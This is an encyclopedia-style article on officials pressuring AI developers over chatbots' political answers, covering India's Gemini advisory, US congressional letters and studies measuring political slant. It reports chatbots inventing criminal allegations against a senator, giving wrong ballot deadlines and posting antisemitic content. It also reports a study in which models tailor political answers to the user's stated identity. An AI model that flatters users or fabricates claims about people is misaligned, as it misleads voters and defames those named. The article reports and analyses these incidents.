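# Informal government pressure on chatbots' political answers after viral controversies

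## What informal pressure on chatbot answers is

Since 2024, government officials in several countries have pressed the companies that develop AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to explain or change particular answers about politics, mostly without passing a law. An early case began in India in February 2024, when a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist" and the reply caused an outcry. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the Minister of State for IT, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke Indian law. Soon afterwards, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, the IT ministry issued an advisory stating that it expected companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users.

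So many people now ask chatbots about politics that a single answer can worry a politician. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, and a 2024 survey in which 27% of voters asked AI tools about elections at least monthly. A third survey, from April 2026, found most adults sceptical of chatbots as a source on politics. MeriTalk's *House Members Press Big AI CEOs on Election Protection Steps* reports that two members of the US House, Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, wrote to seven AI companies in May 2026, arguing that a small bias in a system with tens of millions of users could shape voters' views in ways that no newspaper or broadcaster could.

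### Informal pressure and formal power

Informal pressure is an official's attempt to change a company's conduct through a statement, letter, advisory or inquiry rather than a new statute or a binding order. Americans usually call it jawboning. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, Lakier (2026) defines the word as the use of informal means to push others, usually private companies, to take steps that officials either cannot or do not want to compel. She gives an older example from the early 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning because he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to a price agreement. Today the word mostly refers to pressure over speech, especially on social media.

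Informal pressure includes both requests and threats. Volokh (2025), a law professor writing to a Senate committee, distinguishes officials who persuade through their reasoning and standing from officials who coerce through an open or implied threat of retaliation. American courts treat persuasion and coercion very differently. But a company may have trouble telling which one a regulator's polite request is, because Volokh notes that such a request may carry an unspoken "or else". An official who applies informal pressure has therefore not necessarily done anything wrong. The Knight Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment* counts some of these efforts as a legitimate part of governing and others as probably illegitimate, and Lakier grants that pressure can make powerful technology companies more responsive to public concerns.

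Calvert (2026) argues in *The JAWBONE Act* that legislatures pass laws about speech in public and courts can review them promptly, whereas informal pressure, or jawboning, often takes place in emails, private calls and closed meetings. The chatbot cases fit this contrast only in part, because officials published many of their letters themselves, often with a press release, and the publicity was presumably part of the pressure. But a letter still gives the company no rule or ruling to appeal.

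A binding order legally requires the company to comply. Turkey used one in 2025 after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly posted vulgarities about President Erdogan and his late mother. A prosecutor requested restrictions under the country's internet law and a court ordered them, according to The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it*.

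A condition in a government contract works through money. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from contracting for AI that is not "free from top-down ideological bias", in the wording given in the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless* (2025). A developer can turn down the sale and leave its answers as they are, at the price of the federal business. (Markey attacked the order in letters to six chief executives, and a senator's letter to a chief executive is an informal instrument too.)

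Subpoenas are hard to classify as formal or informal pressure. A subpoena legally requires a company to hand over documents or testify, but it does not require the company to change its chatbot's answers. In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts. If a company changed its chatbot because of such a demand, it would be responding to informal pressure.

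### How a chatbot comes to give a political answer

Nobody at the company writes a chatbot's individual answers, though officials who object to one usually speak as if somebody had. Several layers produce each answer, and the developer controls them to very different degrees.

A chatbot's answers start with its training text. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of writing until it can predict a plausible next word, and the model produces an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. What people have written about a politician therefore affects what the chatbot writes about them. In the Office of Representative Mike Lawler's *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026), Lawler and Gottheimer asked about this text, specifically which data sources the companies use and how they judge the "partisan balance" of those sources.

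The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Commonly, this relies on human preferences. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people mark the one they like best. A second model learns to predict those choices and scores new answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the people marking answers favour balance on contested questions, or caution about living politicians, the chatbot acquires that tendency without a line of code that an official could ask to see.

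The remaining layers take effect during the conversation. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. It may, for instance, tell the model to stay neutral on party politics. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer and use the results in the reply. The Independent reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, looked up Musk's views before commenting on the conflict in the Middle East, although the question had not mentioned him.

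Filters can block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. These filters may vary with how the user accesses the chatbot. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers found that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong voting information. A company spokesperson replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used the programming interface for software developers. The researchers said they had compared the results with those from the web version and found them similar.

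Chatbot answers also vary by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. It nearly always picks the most likely word when a setting called temperature is low, and picks less likely words more often as the temperature rises. Two people who ask the same question at about the same time can therefore get different answers, and only one of those answers may end up in a screenshot.

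A chatbot's refusal to answer a question can come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or a filter, and the user usually cannot tell which. Prem and Kshirsagar list refusal as one of four ways developers handle election questions, along with building in facts from a trusted source, giving neutral information, and sending the user elsewhere.

Even careful outside testing may not show why a chatbot refuses a request. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body set up by Meta, tested ten commercial models with seven kinds of political request. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one critical of Thailand's king or China's leader. The board could not determine why, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training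 data or that the companies might have weighed their legal risks.

How quickly a developer can act depends on which layer it changes. It can rewrite a system prompt, add a filter for a name or topic, or take a model off a website within hours. On 8 July 2025, while Grok's antisemitic posts were spreading on X, the chatbot's account announced that xAI had already acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Daily Kos, a partisan site, quotes the announcement in *Lawmakers on both sides are sick of Musk's dangerous AI*. The senators' letter of complaint came two weeks later, so it cannot have caused that change.

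Google acted about as quickly in the autumn, when it withdrew its model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for software developers. The withdrawal came hours after Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter about false accusations the model had generated against her (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). In this case the timing suggests that the letter prompted the withdrawal, although Google said it wanted to prevent confusion about a model it had never meant for consumers. Gemma remained available through the programming interface (Engadget, *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*).

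Fine-tuning takes longer, usually weeks, because engineers have to assemble examples, train the model and check that they have not spoiled its other answers. Using new training text generally requires a new model, which can take months. The Indian ministry gave companies 15 days to report what they had done, and Lawler and Gottheimer gave them 30 days to reply. A developer that wants to show results by such a deadline will probably use a prompt change, a filter or a refusal. These methods are better at stopping a chatbot from discussing a topic than at making its answers fairer.

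### From the viral answer to the developer's response

Most episodes start when a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, or when the chatbot replies in public, as Grok does on X. The answer spreads and an official objects, often because it was about them or their party's leader. The official then chooses how to apply pressure.

The mildest form of pressure is a public statement. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that the makers of nearly all powerful models were extremely progressive and would embed their worldview in every answer, according to *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, a hostile commentary in The New Republic. He named no particular answer and asked Congress to legislate. A letter with questions and a deadline is a stronger form of pressure. A demand letter is stronger still, because an enforcement official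 asks for documents or answers and names a law that the company may have broken. The Missouri Attorney General did this in July 2025 over chatbots' rankings of presidents.

Informal pressure is backed by some power that the official could use, or could persuade others to use. An attorney general can sue, and a congressional committee can call hearings and issue subpoenas. Sometimes that power is doubtful. Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* notes that attorneys general send letters of this kind even where they have no clear path to enforcement. When 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about sexual images made with Grok, most of their states had announced no formal investigation.

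Officials can also draw power from safe harbour rules, which shield online services from liability for content that others provide, such as a user's defamatory post. The protection applies only if a service meets certain conditions, so an official who can claim that a company has failed them can threaten its protection for all the content it carries. Chatbots fit these rules poorly because the developer's own system composes the answer. The Internet Governance Project noted that India's 2021 rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers. It doubted that the government's broader reading would hold up in court, though a developer could not count on winning either.

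Existing consumer law may become another means of pressure. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a developer may be deceiving its users if it steers a chatbot towards undisclosed aims other than accuracy, as The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains. The possible motives the agency lists include giving in to public pressure over politically inflammatory answers, according to aicentral's *The Hidden Agenda*. On that reading, a developer that changes an answer to end a controversy without disclosing why could create a legal problem for itself.

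The last stage is the developer's response, which can be silence, an explanation, a quick fix or a slower change to the model. An abrupt change in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence of pressure by itself. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the US government's chatbot on America.gov contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election when it launched on 29 September 2026, but had stopped discussing past elections by 1 October. The change prompted speculation about interference, but its cause remained unknown, and no outside developer was visibly under pressure.

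Officials sometimes contact a company before they have identified a legal basis for acting against it. In March 2025, Indian users shared Grok's replies on politics, including one, quoted by DW, that rated the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi above Modi for honesty. The IT ministry contacted X, but its sources told the press that the concern was Hindi slang and abuse, according to PTI's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). A day later, officials said that they had sent no notice and were still trying to work out which law Grok had violated, according to ANI's *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok* (2025).

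The table lists the main episodes that became public. It omits any pressure that officials applied by telephone, and Lakier warns that such secrecy makes the scale of jawboning hard to judge.

| Date | Country | Official | Answer complained of | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | India | Rajeev Chandrasekhar and the IT ministry | Gemini on whether Modi's policies were "fascist" | Advisory |
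| March 2024 | United States | Representative Jim Jordan | Gemini's images of historical figures | Letter requesting documents |
| August 2024 | United States | Five state secretaries of state | Grok's wrong ballot deadlines | Open letter |
| August 2024 | United States | Representative James Comer | Meta AI on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump | Letter |
| March 2025 | India | IT ministry officials | Grok's slang and abuse in Hindi | Talks with X, no notice |
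| July 2025 | United States (Missouri) | Attorney General Andrew Bailey | Four companies' chatbots, on ranking recent presidents on antisemitism | Demand letters |
| July 2025 | United States | Group led by Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford | Grok's antisemitic posts | Letter |
| October and November 2025 | United States | Senator Marsha Blackburn | Gemma's invented criminal allegations against her | Two letters |
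| May 2026 | United States | Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer | Election answers in general | Letter with a 30-day deadline |

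## What one viral answer proves, and what systematic tests find

A genuine screenshot proves that a chatbot gave a certain answer once. Officials who complain about it usually mean that the chatbot tends to answer this way, or that it favours one political side. A single answer is poor evidence for either claim, partly because chatbot answers vary by chance and partly because people mostly share the ones that surprise or anger them.

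### Chance and selection

Suppose a chatbot gives an embarrassing answer to a question in 5% of runs, where each run is a new conversation. If 60 people each ask once and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them sees the embarrassing answer is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. On average, three people see it and the other 57 have nothing worth posting. Popular chatbots have far more than 60 users. If a million people ask a question and the embarrassing answer turns up once in 100,000 runs, about ten of them will get it.

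The same arithmetic applies when a developer says it cannot reproduce an answer. If an engineer tries the question 20 times, an answer with a true rate of 5% has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of never appearing. The engineer needs about 60 runs without the answer to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 5%.

Estimating how often a common answer occurs takes more runs. For a share p measured over n runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one half, a margin of 10 percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10², or about 96 runs, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. The formula assumes a random sample, but a screenshot shows a single run that somebody chose to post.

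How much a chatbot's answers vary depends on the question. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations between −5 and +5, twice a day for 30 days. When the same prompt was repeated immediately, the score changed sign in under 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Answers varied far more in a 2024 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, cited by Vasilyev, which used prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of those prompts, repeated runs differed in accuracy. A viral verdict on a president's record may therefore be typical of the chatbot that gave it, but nobody can tell without asking again.

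### What the picture leaves out

The wording of a question can change a model's answer, so someone who wants a shocking answer can make one more likely by choosing the words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect than the loaded terms (1.14 points against 0.74 on a five-point scale), although some of that effect may be agreement with the assumption.

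A chatbot's answer also depends on earlier parts of the conversation, which a cropped screenshot hides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in over 7,500 conversations, with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT took a position with every kind of user and mirrored the user's own. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused everyone. Two honest people could therefore post contradictory screenshots from the same chatbot, each convinced that theirs showed its real opinion.

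The chatbot may also have changed by the time an official reads the answer. Vasilyev noticed three changes in one month that left little or no trace on screen. When Mistral moved the test account to a new version of its service, the main visible sign was a renamed option, but the scores became milder and the model's stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral verdicts on five days in the week before its successor came out, for unknown reasons. Changes can be larger over longer periods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

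An official who wants to know how a chatbot usually behaves therefore needs the full conversation, the date, the exact product and many repeat runs. Developers can supply some of this from their records, so asking for it is one sensible use of an official letter.

### When one answer is enough

A single answer can prove a complaint when it can be checked against facts outside the chatbot. Gemma's invented criminal allegations against Senator Blackburn could be checked against her actual history, and Grok's wrong ballot deadlines against state election calendars. A voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer is harmed even if the chatbot gave other people the right one. The error rate still matters for estimating how many people the error reached and how urgently it needs fixing.

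A one-sided answer about abortion or a party leader is different, because the official who complains usually believes the chatbot would have treated the other side more kindly. Testing that belief requires asking about the other side too, on enough topics that a few odd answers do not decide the result.

### What the tests of political slant found

In June 2026, the Washington Post put more than two dozen policy questions to six models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%,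 according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

Chance does not explain these results, because the newspaper put each question to each model five times and the shares stayed fairly stable. The 30-word limit is a more serious problem. It leaves little room for two sides, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. But Gemini managed to present both sides within the same limit. The newspaper also reached the models through the programming interface with its own system prompt, so the test probably missed some of the instructions that shape ordinary users' answers. That may partly explain why OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and why Google could not reproduce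 Gemini's few one-sided answers.

The questions came from an earlier study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they collected answers to 30 questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did so for seven of the eight. The Democrats' ratings are the most telling result because they make partisan grievance an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and the models of Musk's xAI came second.

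For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 real questions from Reddit, many of them angry or loaded, on 20 divisive issues. They had 7,434 Americans rate chatbots' answers without knowing which model had written them, on a scale from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval. GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher among people on the liberal side. Grok's two scores were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60.

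The developers' own tests produced more favorable results. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. Its GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

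OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because "all responses" includes recipes, computer code and other answers unrelated to politics. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposite sides, for instance by asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model graded whether both requests got equally helpful, detailed and well-supported replies. Four of the six models tested, including both of Anthropic's, scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness.

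*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compared paired requests, but found much more asymmetry. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Another model then searched each pair of replies for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as attaching caveats to one side only. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a more qualified critique. No commercial model scored above 47.4% for consistent tone, although their helpfulness scores ranged from 64.3% to 87.6%.

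The table shows three of these measurements. The researchers tested different model versions, so the rows compare developers rather than a fixed model.

| Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | Liberal minus conservative approval, on a 0–1 scale (Stray and colleagues) | Even-handedness on paired requests (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 89% (GPT-5) |
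| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | not tested | not tested |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta | not tested | 0.10 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as neutral. A chatbot that writes equally rousing essays for gun control and gun rights, when asked for each, would do well on Anthropic's test because it treats the two requests alike. But the Washington Post's method would mark each essay as one-sided, and a screenshot of either would look like propaganda. A chatbot that refuses both requests makes no political argument, but OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Phan and colleagues mark it as unhelpful.

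Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. Equal approval alone is not enough, since both sides might dislike an answer equally. Grok's answers had roughly this problem. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer was more popular with one side and at least as popular with the other. Answers that gave a short paragraph to each side did best, with average approval of 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and some participants objected to hearing the other side at all.

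Others doubt that balance is the right aim. Hall told Harrison that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. The Decoder objects that on some topics a right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so a chatbot could balance its answer only by misrepresenting the facts. This objection is strong for questions like whether the climate is warming, but much weaker for the death penalty or taxes on the wealthy, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Stray and colleagues chose only issues of the second type, and most of the models still leaned liberal.

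Scores also depend on how the questions are asked. Many older studies gave models a political questionnaire with fixed options. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show that such scores can shift sharply when the user states a political identity. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the user added a sentence claiming to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised the original figure only to 85–93%. When the models were asked who was probably posing the questions without such a sentence, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The usual left-leaning score may therefore partly reflect models tailoring their answers to what such a person would likely want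 to hear.

Models can also lean differently on concrete decisions than on general principles. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and all of them were to the left of the country's parliament. But when eight leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 past Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Grok voted yes only three times, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. The referendum results need some care because GPT-5.4, which matched the public's decision 97.9% of the time, may have remembered some of the outcomes.

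Another concern is that OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the graders are consistent, but models trained on similar text could share the same blind spots. They can also apply the instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them had not really engaged with the request. Anthropic also notes that a stricter list of faults lowers the scores. This probably explains much of the gap between its figures and those of Phan and colleagues.

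Nearly all these tests used American questions, so the lean they measured is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats politicians in India. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots for the 2026 Swedish election and found that their answers tended to converge on the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues found that popular chatbots favoured certain centrist or left-of-centre Danish parties. Models can nevertheless relay party positions fairly. In *Polistemics* (2026), models given good information about German parties scored between 94% and 99% for every party.

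### How far the complaint of slant holds

American officials who say that chatbots lean left are broadly right about the average. The lean shows up in a newspaper's coding of chatbots' answers, in public ratings in which Democrats agreed, and in approval scores on real users' questions, so the weakness of fixed questionnaires cannot explain it. Its size depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5.4's approval gap of 0.12 is about half a step on participants' five-step scale, which is noticeable but too small to call indoctrination. A model that gives only left-leaning arguments four times out of five, however, sounds thoroughly partisan.

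The evidence does not support Vance's stronger claim, made in his speech, that developers' progressive worldview will be in every answer. Gemini usually gave both sides in the newspaper's test. Most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested did better with conservatives than with liberals on school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech. Nor does a political lean show that anyone intended it. Gab's and Musk's models gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, although both owners wanted the opposite. This suggests that the lean came from the training text or the fine-tuning rather than from a decision by the owner. Owners could still steer answers deliberately on single topics. The Decoder suspects this in Grok's answer on transgender rights, which was wholly right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, though one topic is weak evidence.

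There is also no official standard for developers to meet. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that the White House demanded AI free from ideological bias without giving guidance on how to define or measure such bias. Hall and his colleagues' work is one attempt to supply a measure. Without an official standard, an official can cite the test that makes a company look worst, and the company can respond with one it passes.

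Even an agreed measure of political slant would not settle most complaints about a particular answer. Slant is an average over many questions, and a model can score zero by leaning left on half of them and right on the other half. Grok's small approval gap arose partly this way, because it leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A balanced model could also falsely accuse politicians of both parties of crimes at equal rates, and a model that leans left can give a correct answer that embarrasses a conservative.

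The difficulty is greatest when a question forces a verdict on named politicians. All five configurations that Vasilyev tested ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for the second. Trump's supporters and critics will disagree about whether those scores are slanted or fair. Agreement between the models doesn't settle the dispute, because there is no reference answer and the models may share the same errors. Missouri's complaint about how chatbots ranked presidents on antisemitism raised the same problem. Repeating the question would show whether a ranking was typical, but showing that it was wrong would still require an argument about the presidents' records.

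## The ministerial advisory: India and Gemini's answer about Modi

After the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi, India's IT ministry announced a permission requirement, but it lasted only two weeks. The ministry kept most of its other demands, and by 2026 it was trying to make such notices binding.

### The answer and the minister's charge

The complaint was based on a comparison of Gemini's replies to a similar question about three leaders, which an X user had posted and which Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* quotes. Gemini answered that Modi faced accusations of bringing in policies that some experts would call fascist. It cited his party's Hindu nationalist ideology, its crackdown on dissent and its violence against religious minorities. Asked about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Gemini called the question complex and highly contested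 and recommended considering several perspectives. Asked about Donald Trump, it said only that information about elections changes quickly and suggested a Google search.

Three replies are better evidence of unequal treatment than one screenshot, though Gemini could have answered each prompt differently on another try. The Trump reply was probably a standard refusal for election topics, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini would otherwise have written about him, and the comparison with Zelenskyy is more informative. In the Modi answer, Gemini attributed the word "fascist" to experts but presented the crackdown and the violence as facts.

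A journalist at the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note. (The Internet Governance Project attributes the word "malicious" to the minister, but Scroll's more detailed account attributes it to the journalist.) On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the Minister of State for IT, replied to the journalist's post, writing that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 IT Rules, which regulate online services, and several provisions of the criminal code.

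Chandrasekhar had made this argument before, in November 2023, after a user posted an answer in which Bard, Gemini's predecessor, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. According to Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, he said that bias in AI platforms broke the 2021 rules and that aggrieved users could file complaints.

On 24 February, a Google spokesperson said that the company had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and politics, Rediff (2024) reported. Google did not dispute the minister's reading of the law. Chandrasekhar replied on X that safety and trust were a legal obligation and that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", according to the Cyprus Mail. He added that India's citizens were not to be experimented on with unreliable models,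 The Tribune reported.

He later told the Times of India that the government had sent Google a notice demanding an explanation, and that Google had apologised and called its platform unreliable. Lokmat Times' *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* repeats the claim. Google's statement to the press contained no apology, so the account of an apology depends on the minister's word.

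### The advisory of 1 March and its replacement

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued its advisory on 1 March. The text, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), mentions neither Gemini nor Modi. According to India Today NE's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, the ministry presented it as a continuation of a December 2023 advisory, which had grown out of concern about deepfakes and reminded online services to tell users what content the rules prohibit. The link to the Gemini answer is therefore an inference from the timing, the minister's remarks and two of the new demands, which concerned bias and elections. The inference is strong because Chandrasekhar himself brought up Google's excuse when he discussed the permission requirement with the Times of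 India. But India was also weeks away from a general election, and the ministry had been working on deepfakes for months.

The permission requirement caused the most alarm. It covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models offered to users on the "Indian Internet". Companies also had to label such models with a warning that the output might be wrong. Google had used the word "unreliable" in its defence a week earlier.

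Companies could easily have read the advisory as either a request or an order. The ministry "advised" them to comply and "requested" a report within 15 days on what they had done. But it also said that permission "must" come first, and it warned of prosecution for breaches of the IT Act, India's main internet law, or its rules.

According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, the advisory went to eight services or groups of services, including Google, Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter and Microsoft. Startups protested anyway, because its text did not limit it to large companies. On 4 March, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it applied only to "significant platforms" and that startups were exempt. In a second post that day, he said that companies putting undertested AI on the public internet could protect themselves from liability by asking permission first.

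These posts did not resolve the problem. Sinha (2024) points out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform". Chandrasekhar may have meant a "significant social media intermediary", which the rules define as a social network with at least five million registered users in India. But a startup's lawyer would still have had to weigh a minister's social media post against an official document that contained no such exemption.

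On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The table compares the two versions, using the text of the first and accounts of the second by datenschutz notizen, the lawyer Tripathy (2024, in *Analysis*) and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Subject | Advisory of 1 March 2024 | Advisory of 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed before offering undertested or unreliable models | Dropped |
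| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Labelling of unreliable models | Warning that output may be wrong, with a consent pop-up suggested | Kept |
| Bias | Systems must not permit "any bias or discrimination" | Kept |
| Elections | Systems must not threaten the integrity of the electoral process | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Companies must not let users share it by means of AI | Kept |
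| Synthetic media and possible misinformation | Permanent label or metadata that can identify the source | Kept, with metadata that can also identify whoever alters the content |
| Consequences | Possible prosecution of companies and identified users | Kept |

In its second advisory, the ministry dropped the demands that most worried startups but kept the two closest to the original complaint, those on bias and elections. A minister who objected to another answer about Modi could have cited this advisory as easily as the first, but he could no longer have asked why Google had released the model without permission.

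The bias demand was also the hardest to obey. A company can quickly add a warning label to a chatbot, but it cannot guarantee that the chatbot will never give a biased answer. Tripathy notes that bias can enter a model at any stage from design to deployment, and that some of it appears only when people use the model in a particular context. Many Indian languages give nouns a gender, for example, so a method for reducing gender bias in English may not work in Hindi. The ministry did not define bias or suggest how to test for it.

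### How safe harbour gives an advisory its force

The ministry's leverage came from India's safe harbour, section 79 of the IT Act, which protects only "intermediaries". The Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* explains that this definition is broad enough to include social networks, search engines, telecom companies and cyber cafés.

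The protection can apply to an intermediary that only provides access to a communication system, or to one that does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter what it contains. In either case, the intermediary must also carry out "due diligence", as set out in the IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b) lists prohibited kinds of content, including obscene material, impersonation and misinformation. An intermediary must tell its users about these prohibitions and make reasonable efforts to stop them from posting such content.

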